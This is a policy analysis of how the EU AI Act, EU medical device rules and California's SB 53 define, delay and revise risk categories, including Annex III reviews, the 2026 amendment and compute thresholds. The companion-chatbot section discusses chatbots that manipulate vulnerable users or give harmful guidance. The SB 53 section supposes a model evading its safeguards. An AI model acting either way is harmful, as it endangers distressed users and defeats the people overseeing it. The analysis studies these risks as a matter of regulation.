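Under the old directive, makers could place many medical apps in class I and declare compliance themselves. The regulation's Rule 11 puts software in at least class IIa if doctors or patients use its information to make decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The software belongs in class IIb if such a decision could cause serious deterioration or lead to surgery, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. An app that suggests whether a mole needs a biopsy can no longer stay in class I merely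 because it doesn't touch the patient. AI in a device can also count as high-risk under Annex I of the AI Act if the device's class requires outside assessment.

Europe has taken longer to apply this category than it took to write it. The regulation was due to take effect in May 2020, but lawmakers postponed it by a year because of the pandemic. Many products already on sale had until May 2024 to comply. In 2023, with notified bodies short of capacity, lawmakers extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for most higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for others. The 2028 deadline applies to software that Rule 11 moved out of class I if its maker declared compliance before May 2021 and meets certain conditions.

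In December 2025 the Commission proposed a broad revision of the regulation that would put some software in lower classes. The European Parliament and the Council must agree to the change. If it passes before the end of 2028, some apps could formally move to a higher class and back to a lower one without their makers ever having to meet the stricter duties. That would spare companies an unnecessary expense if Rule 11 was too broad. But lawmakers would have revised the rule without seeing how those products performed under it, and companies that complied early would have spent money on duties their slower competitors avoided.

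### Limits of the comparison with AI

US device law and the AI Act treat unfamiliar products in opposite ways. A device with no precedent starts in the highest class, and its maker has to justify a lower one. An AI use that isn't in Annex III normally has no high-risk duties unless Annex I covers it, and someone has to justify adding it. An early mistake in US device law is therefore more likely to delay a harmless invention, while an early omission from Annex III is more likely to let a harmful use spread. De Novo corrected an overly cautious default in device law, which Annex III does not share.

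Devices are also easier to group than AI models. A hip replacement has one purpose, and the next version usually resembles the last. GAO estimated that 86% of the class II and III devices the FDA cleared through 510(k) in fiscal years 2005 to 2007 had the same technological characteristics as an earlier device. A developer can give a general-purpose AI model new abilities with an update, and customers can use the model for purposes the developer never considered. It would be hard to judge whether two models are equivalent if they run the same CV-screening tool but make different mistakes.

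Harm from a device is often visible, since a patient in pain goes to a doctor, who may find the implant responsible. Even so, the Institute of Medicine found the available data too weak to support confident conclusions about the safety of devices cleared through 510(k). Rejected job applicants have less evidence that an AI system was responsible, so regulators who relied on complaints to correct Annex III would probably learn more slowly than the FDA did about mesh.

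Liability is unlikely to fill the gap to the same extent. An injured patient can point to a particular implant and claim the cost of further surgery, but a rejected applicant would have to show that a fairer tool would have led to a job. If Rogers is right that fear of lawsuits helped keep lightly regulated devices safe, removing duties from CV tools could have worse results than removing them from ventilator tubing.

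His age thresholds don't transfer to AI either. A device type can stay recognisable for 30 years, which gives researchers time to find out how it fails. Large language models have existed for only about a decade, and companies replace individual models within months. Officials could instead measure experience by the number of people a tool has assessed, but they would have to decide how much of that experience still counted after the seller replaced the underlying model.

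The delays are more relevant to AI than the details of device technology. The FDA kept hip implants on the lighter review route because full reviews were expensive and it faced no consequences for missing its deadline. Europe postponed its device rules partly because it had too few certifiers. A government that writes AI categories before it has enough people to apply them could have the same problems, even if it chooses the categories well.

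## How the EU AI Act's annexes are amended

The FDA can move a type of device between classes by its own order after consulting a panel and the public. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can change only some parts of the high-risk category itself, and the others need a new law from the European Parliament and the Council. A newly recognised danger may therefore get a category within months or only after years, depending on which part of the Act has to change.

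### Two routes into the high-risk class

Under Article 6, an AI system can become high-risk through Annex I or Annex III. Annex I covers AI that is a product regulated by one of the listed laws, or a safety component of one, if that law requires an outside assessment before sale. Software that helps steer a surgical robot is a typical example.

Whether AI in a product is high-risk under Annex I depends on classifications in other laws, so the annex's reach can change without anyone amending the AI Act. If the EU moves some medical software down to class I, as the Commission proposed in December 2025, makers of that software will no longer need an outside assessment, so AI in those products will stop being high-risk under Annex I.

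Annex III covers particular uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A provider can use the exemption in Article 6(3) if its system poses no significant risk and does one of four limited jobs: performing a narrow procedural task, improving finished human work, detecting patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or preparing for an assessment.

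The exemption never applies to systems that profile people. A tool that scores applicants on their personal characteristics profiles them, so its seller could not use the exemption even if the scoring were only a preparatory step.

### What the Commission can change without a new law

Article 7 lets the Commission add, modify or delete uses in Annex III by delegated act. To add a use, it must show that the use belongs to one of the eight areas and that the risk to health, safety or fundamental rights is at least equal to that from uses already on the list. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first review of the list, gives some of the factors the Commission must consider, including the system's purpose, how widely people are likely to use it, the data it processes and the harm it has done or could do. The Commission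 cannot add a use just because it is new or the public is concerned about it.

Later additions are therefore judged against the original list. For example, software that scores prospective tenants for landlords can, like the CV tool, shut people out of something they need and repeat past discrimination. Comparing it with CV screening might favour adding it to the list, while comparing it with facial recognition by the police might not. Article 7 does not specify which listed use to compare against, and the European Commission considers that it has some discretion in applying the criteria.

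Deleting a use is also difficult. The Commission has to show that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection under EU law. A seller's evidence that compliance is expensive meets neither condition.

Under the AI Act's amended text, Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt these acts at any time. That power runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

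The Commission cannot, on its own, amend the eight high-risk areas in Annex III, the product laws in Annex I or the list of banned practices. The European Commission's *Article 112* page gives the schedule for reviewing each part.

| Part of the Act | Who can change it | Required review |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in Annex III | Commission, by delegated act | Every year |
| Areas in Annex III | Parliament and Council | By 2 August 2028, then every four years |
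| Banned practices in Article 5 | Parliament and Council | Every year |
| Product laws in Annex I | Parliament and Council | As part of the general review by 2 August 2029, then every four years |

These deadlines require only a review of the rule, not a change to it. The Commission can also propose new legislation before a deadline if it thinks an amendment is necessary.

This arrangement combines early codification with learning, because lawmakers fixed the areas in 2024 but left the uses within them open to revision. A company whose product lies well outside all eight areas has a more predictable position, since the Commission cannot add the product to Annex III on its own. But if the product turns out to be dangerous, the public has to wait for the slower procedure.

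### The first review

The Commission published its first yearly review on 20 May 2026, almost 22 months after the Act entered into force. It proposed no change to Annex III.

Much of the evidence was already a year old. In May and June 2025 the Commission consulted member states' representatives on the AI Board. Many member states saw no need to amend the list, and seven confirmed this in writing. The Commission then held a public consultation from 6 June to 18 July. Of the 547 responses, 150 came from companies, 93 from associations and 56 from civil society organisations.

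About 20% of respondents, or roughly 110, suggested adding uses or areas, or widening existing uses. The European Commission reports that a substantial number considered the list adequate, but this is weak evidence of agreement because the Commission counted everyone who did not comment on the question as satisfied. That would include a software company that answered only the questions about its own product.

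The Commission analysed 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025 to find out what harm AI had already done. They came from an OECD database compiled with AI from public sources, mostly news reports. Almost half of the incidents fell outside the Act or under other EU laws, such as privacy and copyright law. About 10% involved products that Annex I was likely to cover, mainly medical devices and self-driving vehicles. Some of the rest were hypothetical dangers or deepfakes without proper labels.

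The Commission closely examined about 30% of the incidents, which would be around 1,100. Roughly two-thirds of these concerned banned practices or candidates for a ban. The other third, perhaps 380 incidents, concerned areas in Annex III.

Many incidents in this last group matched uses already on the list, including CV scanning and software that flagged people receiving housing benefits for possible fraud. Others involved lower risks, such as cameras that detect traffic offences. But a considerable number fell within a listed area without clearly matching any listed use. Many of these were political disinformation campaigns, usually with fake videos or images. They fall under democratic processes in area 8, but the use listed there covers systems intended to influence elections or voting, and general video generators have many other purposes.

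The Commission also considered uses that member states and respondents had suggested.

| Suggested use | Nearest area | Commission's response |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant screening, and eligibility for telecoms or utilities | Essential services | Monitor, and clarify some questions in guidelines |
| Car, home and disability insurance | Essential services | Monitor, and clarify some questions in guidelines |
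| Debt collection | Essential services or justice | Monitor |
| Licences for driving, firearms or explosives | None identified | Little evidence of high risk so far; monitor |
| Tools for people teaching themselves | Education | Risk usually lower than for listed uses |
| AI companions and mental support chatbots | None identified | Monitor and collect evidence |

News reports are a poor basis for deciding most of these cases, because journalists cover a fake video of a minister but usually not one tenant's rejection. The European Commission acknowledges that the database is incomplete and unverified, many incidents happened outside Europe, and the summaries are often too short to classify, so it mostly avoids exact proportions.

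The Commission's main reason for leaving Annex III unchanged was that nobody had enough experience, since the high-risk duties had not begun and the guidelines on classification were unfinished. Member states had made the same point in 2025. The lack of experience is a good reason not to delete a use from the annex, because nobody can yet tell how well the duties work.

It is less persuasive as a reason not to add a use to the annex. Once the duties begin, sellers of CV-screening tools will have to report serious incidents, but sellers of tenant-screening software will not, unless their software falls under a listed use. The rules will therefore produce the most information about uses already in the annex. The Commission hopes to learn about others by asking national authorities to look for unlisted systems within the annex's eight areas, and it expects regulatory sandboxes to help. Authorities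 will still depend heavily on complaints and outside research for information about those systems.

The next yearly review, due in 2026, may have little new evidence to draw on, because lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties and so delayed the experience the Commission was waiting for. The Commission has said it will pay particular attention to the uses it flagged, and will coordinate data collection at national and EU level before the review.

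### AI companions and therapy chatbots

AI companions have raised concern but don't fit the procedure for adding high-risk uses. A company might sell a chatbot that talks to anxious or lonely users every evening, remembers what they told it and suggests what to do about their problems. One member state asked whether self-help chatbots like this should be high-risk, and several consultation respondents raised the same concern.

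Whether the chatbot is high-risk depends first on what the company claims it can do. If the company markets it as a treatment for depression, it probably counts as a medical device. Rule 11 of the medical device regulation would then probably require an outside assessment, which could make the chatbot high-risk under Annex I. If the company sells similar software as a "wellbeing companion", it may avoid both the assessment and the high-risk classification, although users might rely on it just as much.

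A companion chatbot can also break the law without being high-risk. Article 5 bans systems that use manipulative techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities and so cause significant harm. The European Commission thinks the most harmful chatbots may fall under these bans. But a chatbot whose developer meant it to give good advice would be hard to describe as manipulative, even if its advice was poor and some users came to harm.

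Annex III covers some AI companions because it lists emotion recognition, which the Act defines as inferring emotions from biometric data. A chatbot that detects sadness in a user's voice could therefore be high-risk, while one that infers it from typed messages probably would not be. This distinction has little to do with the main worry about these products, which is that someone in distress may follow harmful guidance.

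Most AI companions match no listed use, according to the Commission. To add them, it would have to place them in one of the eight areas, and none covers health or wellbeing in general. Essential services may be the nearest, because it includes decisions about who receives public benefits and health insurance, but companions don't make such decisions. Classifying them under that heading would stretch it considerably and make a court challenge more likely.

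If the Commission found a suitable area, it would still have to compare the risks, for example by judging whether a chatbot that worsens a mental health crisis is at least as dangerous as software that unfairly rejects job applicants. The harm from the chatbot could be more severe, but the Commission would also have to estimate how often it occurs and whether the chatbot caused it. In its review, the Commission did not make this comparison and decided to see first how the bans, disclosure duties and other laws work in practice.

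Since August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to make sure that people know they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious. This disclosure gives users of companion apps limited protection, because they normally know already. EU law on online platforms and personal data may provide further safeguards, but the Commission accepts that it needs more evidence about whether they are adequate.

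Adding a new area would require legislation. If the Commission waited until August 2028 to propose it, Parliament and the Council could adopt it by spring 2029, taking about eight months as they did with the 2026 amendment. If they took about 38 months, as they did with the original Act, they would adopt it in autumn 2031. Companies would probably get more time after that before the new duties applied.

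One reason not to rush is that "companion" could cover a grief counsellor, a friendly language tutor and a game character, and the full high-risk duties would be excessive for many of these products. Another is that a legislature can consider a narrower rule, such as special duties for products that children use. But the Commission can begin that work at any time, and the 2028 deadline should not determine when it does.

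*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Act's Advisory Forum, a group of outside organisations that advises the Commission, met on 16 November 2026 and discussed AI companions and AI agents as possible topics for future advice.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

While the Commission was finishing its review, Parliament and the Council were negotiating changes through ordinary legislation. The result was Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties for Annex III uses were due to begin.

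| Part of the Act | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for Annex III uses | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for Annex I products | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Annex I, Section A | Annex I, Section B |
| Banned practices | Eight points in Article 5(1) | Ten points |
| List of uses in Annex III | Eight areas | No change |

#### Fixed dates and products already on sale

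In November 2025 the Commission proposed linking the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other support. Annex III duties would have begun six months after the Commission confirmed that enough of this support was ready, and no later than 2 December 2027. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. The law firm Paul, Weiss points out that fixed dates give businesses more certainty, but mean the duties will begin even if the standards are late.

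The Commission's version resembled the automatic triggers Bennear and Wiener describe, except that an official would have had to decide when the condition was met. A company would not have known its deadline until six months beforehand, and might have had a reason to keep the standards from being finished early. The fixed date removes that incentive, although companies may now hope that lawmakers will postpone the date again.

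The new dates also affect which products avoid the duties. A high-risk system that is on the market before the duties start to apply to it has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Under the European Union's regulation, the date of the first sale applies to all later copies of the same type and model. A company that first sells its CV tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling that version to new private customers for years without meeting the high-risk duties. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

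This exception spares companies from rebuilding old products but may discourage them from improving them. If the seller learns in 2028 that its tool rejects too many older applicants, redesigning it could make the full duties apply. How much this matters depends on what authorities count as a significant change. Most software companies update their products often, so the exception may be more useful to makers of physical equipment.

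#### A clearer definition of "safety component"

The amendment also changed the definition of a safety component, on which much of Annex I depends. A component still qualifies if it performs a safety function or if its failure endangers people or property. The new text defines a safety function as one intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. AI used only for convenience, efficiency, automation or quality control does not qualify if that use is unrelated to safety.

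However, under the next paragraph of the new law, any system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. Suppose a factory uses AI to move goods along the shortest route. If a fault would only slow the work, the system is not a safety component. If a fault could send a vehicle into workers, it is one, even if its seller describes it as a way to save time.

The change also affects Annex III, although lawmakers did not amend its list. The critical infrastructure area covers AI used as a safety component in services such as electricity or water supply, so a clearer definition of "safety component" may exclude some software that maintains or optimises those services. Respondents to the Commission's consultation had instead wanted the area to cover more of the systems that keep infrastructure running.

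A separate provision excludes from the high-risk category products that need outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as their effect on radio frequencies. Without it, a harmless AI feature in a wireless product could have become high-risk because of the product's radio.

#### Machinery

Although machinery has moved to Section B, the Commission must now write AI requirements for it into the EU's Machinery Regulation by delegated act. These must reflect the AI Act's main duties, including risk management, human oversight, quality management and incident reporting, and must apply by 2 August 2028. The stated purpose is to avoid overlapping rules while keeping a consistent level of protection.

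Two officials of the European Trade Union Confederation, writing in Social Europe, illustrate the danger with a forklift truck whose AI system fails to detect a person and apply the emergency brake. There is no record of whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. They argue that workers are in limbo for two years, until the new requirements apply. Manufacturers may use AI Act standards in the meantime, but these are voluntary and cannot substitute for the legal right that workers lack.

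The gap in protection for forklift drivers is less unusual than it seems, because AI in lifts, toys and medical devices will not have to meet the AI Act's high-risk duties before 2 August 2028 either. If the Commission meets its deadline, forklift drivers will get similar protection on the same day. The danger is that the Commission will miss the deadline, which, like the FDA's 1995 deadline for older class III devices, binds the regulator and not the manufacturers.

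The confederation's officials also worry that narrowing the definition of "safety component" further could exclude AI-assisted braking. The present definition seems unlikely to exclude it, because an emergency brake is meant to prevent injury and its failure can kill someone.

For products that stay in Section A, the Commission must by 2 August 2027 adopt delegated acts that identify where existing product laws already provide equal or better protection. It may then limit the matching AI Act duties, but it cannot lower the overall level of protection. The Commission can therefore reduce what a category requires without moving any product out of it.

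#### Two new bans

The two new bans concern child sexual abuse material and realistic intimate images of identifiable people made without their consent. Companies may not sell apps built to produce such material. They also may not sell a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material with it and the company lacks reasonable safeguards. A person who uses AI breaks the ban only if they do so in order to create the material, so producing it by accident is not a violation.

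The European Commission's review concluded that the existing bans did not cover these systems. The bans on manipulation and exploitation concern AI that leads people into harmful behaviour, but someone can make a fake intimate image without the victim using the system. The review appeared two weeks after negotiators agreed on the amendment, so this finding may have had little influence on the final text. Still, lawmakers responded to a specific harm during the passage of a single proposal, which suggests that requiring legislation does not always cause long delays.

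### Standards and guidelines that arrived late

Technical standards matter to companies because the high-risk duties are broad. The provider of a CV tool, for example, must use suitable data and make its product accurate enough for its purpose. Harmonised standards are supposed to turn these duties into tests and procedures, but they gain legal effect only once the Commission publishes a reference to them in the Official Journal.

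The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these documents in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's timeline, they missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then a revised deadline of August 2025.

The first standard covers quality management, meaning the procedures a company uses to control its work and document its decisions. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it on 30 July. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Official Journal published a Commission decision. The other standards were still in development that month. A seller of CV tools can now follow an official standard for organising its compliance work, but no harmonised standard covers the tool's technical requirements.

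The first usable standard came 41 months after the request. From 14 October 2026, the standards bodies had less than 14 months to finish the rest before the Annex III duties begin. They were working on several documents at once, so the time taken for the first does not show how long each of the others will take. But companies also need time to read a standard, test their products and fix what fails.

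The Act can legally be enforced without standards. Caroli notes in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* that companies can prove compliance in other ways, and considers the member states' delays more important. A member state must designate a national authority before that authority can inspect a CV tool or punish its seller. In May 2026, 21 months after the Act entered into force, the Commission reported that governments were still designating these authorities.

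The Commission also missed its deadline of 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on Article 6, with examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that it released drafts for consultation on 19 May. In its review, published the next day, the Commission gave the lack of guidelines as a reason for not changing Annex III. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* points out that, oddly, companies received the explanation they had requested just as the deadlines were moving. The guidelines were still a draft in late July.

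According to Paul, Weiss, the draft would not let a company that sells a general-purpose chatbot avoid the high-risk category by forbidding customers to screen job applicants in its terms of service if its marketing promotes that use. The company would have to exclude high-risk uses clearly and consistently in all its materials. The draft also treats an AI agent as a whole, so a provider cannot avoid the category by dividing a hiring process into small procedural tasks.

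Guidelines that interpret the Act can change how many products fall under Annex III without a delegated act or a new law. They are therefore the quickest way to respond to new technology, but also the least secure, since a court may interpret the Act differently.

### Whether the delay addressed the problem

In the regulation's preamble, EU lawmakers attribute the postponement to standards and national authorities that were not ready on time, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. They add that starting on schedule could have raised costs without a corresponding benefit, and that authorities in different countries might have applied the same duty differently. Parliament presented the changes as a way to help companies while keeping the Act's main provisions and risk-based approach.

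The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues against the remedy in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). She says the Act's main faults lie in its design, so later dates merely give companies "more time to remain uncertain". She gives the delay for Annex III uses as 17 months, but it is 16 by the dates in the Official Journal.

She objects to the standards not only because they are late but also because they have to work across fields as different as health care, policing and education, and a procedure that suits one may mean little in another. Stern saw a similar difficulty with medical devices. The amendment only partly addresses this problem, by requiring the Commission to request further standards that combine AI Act duties with those in particular product laws. But these new standards should build on the general ones, most of which do not exist yet, and they will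 not help a seller of recruitment software whose product falls only under Annex III.

Raposo also doubts that enough certifiers can assess AI under several laws at once. The amendment lets certifiers submit a single application under the AI Act and the relevant product law, and lets some existing certifiers assess AI while they apply. This should reduce paperwork, but it does not train certifiers to examine neural networks. A shortage of certifiers has already delayed the medical device regulation.

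She is less convincing when she treats the amendment as mostly a change of dates. The changes to machinery and safety components affect which rules companies must follow, and she praises the new ban on intimate images as a good response to a specific problem. Extra time is also useful if officials use it well. A company that could not find a standard in August 2026 may have several by December 2027, and national authorities may have hired the staff to answer its questions.

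AlgorithmWatch also criticises the amendment in *The AI Omnibus*, but it wants to keep the Act's demands on high-risk systems, which Raposo considers excessive. It argues that the Commission should have provided guidance, money and enforcement instead of reopening a law whose main safeguards had not yet applied. Raposo and AlgorithmWatch both object that lawmakers changed the timetable before the Commission, the governments and the standards bodies had finished their work.

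Some delay was probably hard to avoid by the summer of 2026. The Act would otherwise have imposed detailed duties on companies while several governments had nobody to enforce them. That would have favoured large companies, which can pay lawyers to interpret an unclear requirement, and left smaller ones to guess. But for another 16 months, job applicants lack protections that lawmakers had already judged necessary, and the amendment provides nothing in their place.

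Lawmakers could have started by requiring registration and incident reports in August 2026, since neither depends on a technical standard. This would have given the Commission information for its yearly reviews, although some countries did not yet have authorities to receive the reports.

The postponement will be easier to defend if the Commission publishes the missing guidance soon. Its guidelines on overlapping product laws are due by 1 August 2027, and its guidance on monitoring products after sale is due by 2 September 2027, only three months before the Annex III duties begin. The Commission also plans a broader "digital fitness check" of EU rules for the first quarter of 2027, according to the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*. If that leads to a new proposal, lawmakers could be renegotiating the high-risk category again before any seller of CV tools has had to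 comply with its requirements.

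## General-purpose models and compute thresholds

The seller of the CV tool knows it is used for hiring, but if the tool runs on a rented language model, the company that trained the model may not. Other customers could be using the same model to draft wedding speeches or check tax returns, so a law that sorts systems by purpose has no obvious category for it. The EU and California each adopted a compute threshold, a number of training operations above which a law presumes that a model needs extra oversight.

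### Why the 2021 proposal left a gap

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by what their providers intended them to do. This works for a CV-screening tool because its purpose indicates who could be harmed and what a test should measure. It also puts the duties on a company that can usually meet them, since the seller of a single-purpose product tends to control its data and design.

Neither advantage applies to a general-purpose model. Its provider could truthfully say that it intended no high-risk use. The company that turned the model into a CV tool would then bear the duties, and might have to explain training data it had never seen. Lawmakers could have classified any model that someone might use for hiring as high-risk, but that would have covered almost all large language models, including those that nobody used for any listed purpose.

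The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act classified high-risk systems by their intended purpose, which left a gap for general-purpose models. That gap looked smaller then than it does now. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, while governments were still negotiating over general-purpose AI under heavy lobbying. The final law, adopted in 2024, still classifies high-risk systems by intended purpose but adds a separate class for general-purpose models.

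### The EU's presumption at 10^25

All providers of general-purpose models have some duties under the Act, such as publishing a summary of their training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk. The Commission's 2025 guidelines, which PPC Land (2025) reproduces, describe systemic risks as risks that are specific to the most advanced models and can have a significant impact on the EU market.

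According to the text of Article 51 on Prighter, a model enters this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which regulators judge with technical tools and benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can make that decision on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

Because capabilities are difficult to judge, the law presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. The provider of a model above this threshold can argue that the model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below it.

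A model also has to be general-purpose. A model that can only transcribe speech does not qualify, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

### California's definition at 10^26

SB 53, California's disclosure law for frontier developers, sets its compute threshold ten times higher. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model, the law's term for a broadly trained general-purpose model, whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Because the threshold is part of the definition rather than a presumption, a developer can't exempt a model above it by arguing that the model is harmless, and officials can't designate a model below it as a frontier model.

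Later training counts towards the total. If a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the original run and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results on tasks, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is covered. Without this rule, a developer could avoid coverage by stopping the first run just below the threshold and calling the remaining training something else.

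The result is less clear if two companies share the training. Suppose one trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and releases it, and a start-up adds 2 × 10^25. The finished model seems to exceed the threshold. But a "frontier developer" is someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing to meet the threshold, and neither company has. On that reading, a frontier model could exist without a frontier developer responsible for it.

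The definition doesn't mention failed experiments or the compute another model uses to generate training data. A company could therefore use far more than 10^26 operations to develop a model that falls below the threshold.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

A developer can calculate its training compute when it books the chips. Suppose it rents 30,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Together they perform about 10^24 operations a day, so the training run would pass the EU's threshold on the tenth day and California's after a little over three months. PPC Land quotes the Commission's reasoning that large training runs need considerable planning, including allocating computing in advance. Providers therefore have to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they will.

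Training compute is also hard to dispute. Two laboratories can test the same model for dangerous knowledge and get different results because one wrote better prompts, but they should roughly agree on how many operations the training took. An outsider can check that figure against chip orders and electricity bills.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, calls compute a useful proxy for a model's capabilities. Models trained with more compute have generally been able to do more, but the relationship depends on the methods in use, which change over time.

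### Why a fixed number drifts

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and benchmarks on a single scale so that they could compare models that never took the same tests. They estimated that algorithms were becoming about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today takes 10^26 / 6^t operations after t years. The table also shows a rate half as fast.

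| Years later | Sixfold gain a year | Threefold gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

At the faster rate, the computing needed to match a model that had only just crossed California's line would fall below the level that triggers the EU's presumption after about 15 months, and to less than a third of that level after two years. At the slower rate, it would take about 25 months to fall below the EU's line, so even a large error in the estimate would only postpone the problem. The calculation assumes that the average gain applies to the ability in question, but the computing needed for a particular dangerous skill could fall faster or more slowly than the average.

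As computing gets cheaper and developers buy more of it, more models cross any fixed threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either cope with many models or raise the threshold over time.

These two trends are reasons to move the threshold in opposite directions. If the category is meant for the few most advanced models at any given time, the threshold should rise as the leaders pull ahead. It should fall if the category is meant to cover every model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because equally dangerous models can be trained with less and less computing. The EU's text leans towards the first aim, since it ties the threshold to the "state of the art". Someone worried about catastrophic misuse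 has more reason to want the category to cover every dangerous model.

### Claude models below California's line

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the company's Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. These included models that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*.

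According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. This matters in California, where that training counts toward the compute threshold. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that the word "most" allows for the possibility that the largest Claude models used more.

Kaplan also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier in future without any single training run exceeding 10^26 operations, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. If he is right, the law could eventually not cover a leading company at all.

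What SB 53 still requires of a developer depends on whether it has ever crossed the compute threshold. A company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, one frontier model, and the definition sets no end date for that status. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million is a "large" one. Large developers must publish a safety framework, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes as applying to the organisation. Most of the other duties apply to particular frontier models. The table assumes that the company's revenue is above $500 million.

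| Duty | Model above 10^26 | Model below 10^26, developer has trained another above it | Model below 10^26, developer has never crossed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Yes | Yes, but it may not have to cover this model | No |
| Publish a report when releasing the model | Yes | No | No |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Yes | No | No |
| Report critical safety incidents involving the model | Yes | No | No |

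If Nesov's reading is correct, Anthropic is in the middle column for most of its 2026 releases. It still needs a framework, but SB 53 would not require it to tell the state if one of the smaller models evaded its safeguards. Companies can report voluntarily, but California adopted the law to get evidence it could not count on them to volunteer. The missing reports would concern some of the most capable models on the market.

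The third column is more worrying for the long term, because a new company could use the efficient methods from the start, earn billions and never become a frontier developer.

凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has wanted the threshold for large developers lowered to 10^25 operations since June 2026. A company that asks for a stricter rule on its own products is more believable than one asking for an exemption, though the change would also bind its competitors. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a 10^25 threshold could raise costs for smaller developers and favour better-funded laboratories. He puts leading models at around 10^27 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. His figure and Kaplan's can both be right, because companies train their models differently and Kaplan did not give a number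 for every Claude model. Sacks's objection about small companies is weaker if the heavier duties keep a revenue condition like the one in SB 53.

### Who can change the number

The European Commission can change the EU's threshold by delegated act. Article 51, in the version on ai-act-law.eu, requires it to do so "when necessary", for example because of algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. The Commission may also add benchmarks and other indicators. The article sets no deadline for a decision, so the Commission can keep deciding that a change is not yet necessary.

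LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal Commission note in February 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. The note gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, which could have made the class less dependent on a single number. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April experts and national governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months. The review appears to have produced no new threshold by early December, four months after the rules for these models became enforceable.

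California has the reverse arrangement, with a deadline but no power to act on the result. Its Department of Technology must send the legislature yearly recommendations on the definitions, the first by 1 January 2027. The department accepted public comments only until June 2026, six months before Kaplan's essay, but it can still consider the essay because the law requires it to assess recent evidence.

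The law also requires the department to consider whether developers can tell before training that they will be covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The department must follow a federal definition if one exists and suits the law's purpose. These criteria favour keeping a compute threshold even if the figure changes, since few other measures are as simple or available as early.

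In November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced separate proposals for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, with independent testing during training, development and deployment. If the legislature agreed, the 10^26 threshold could matter less, because developers below it would no longer be exempt from every safety duty. They would still need to know how much testing the state expected, so the standards would probably include some dividing line.

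### Compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that regulators should use compute to identify models that may be risky, not to measure how dangerous they are. Regulators would then examine those models through notifications, evaluations and risk assessments, and the results would help determine which safeguards each model needs. The paper also recommends updating the thresholds and adding other measures as the technology changes.

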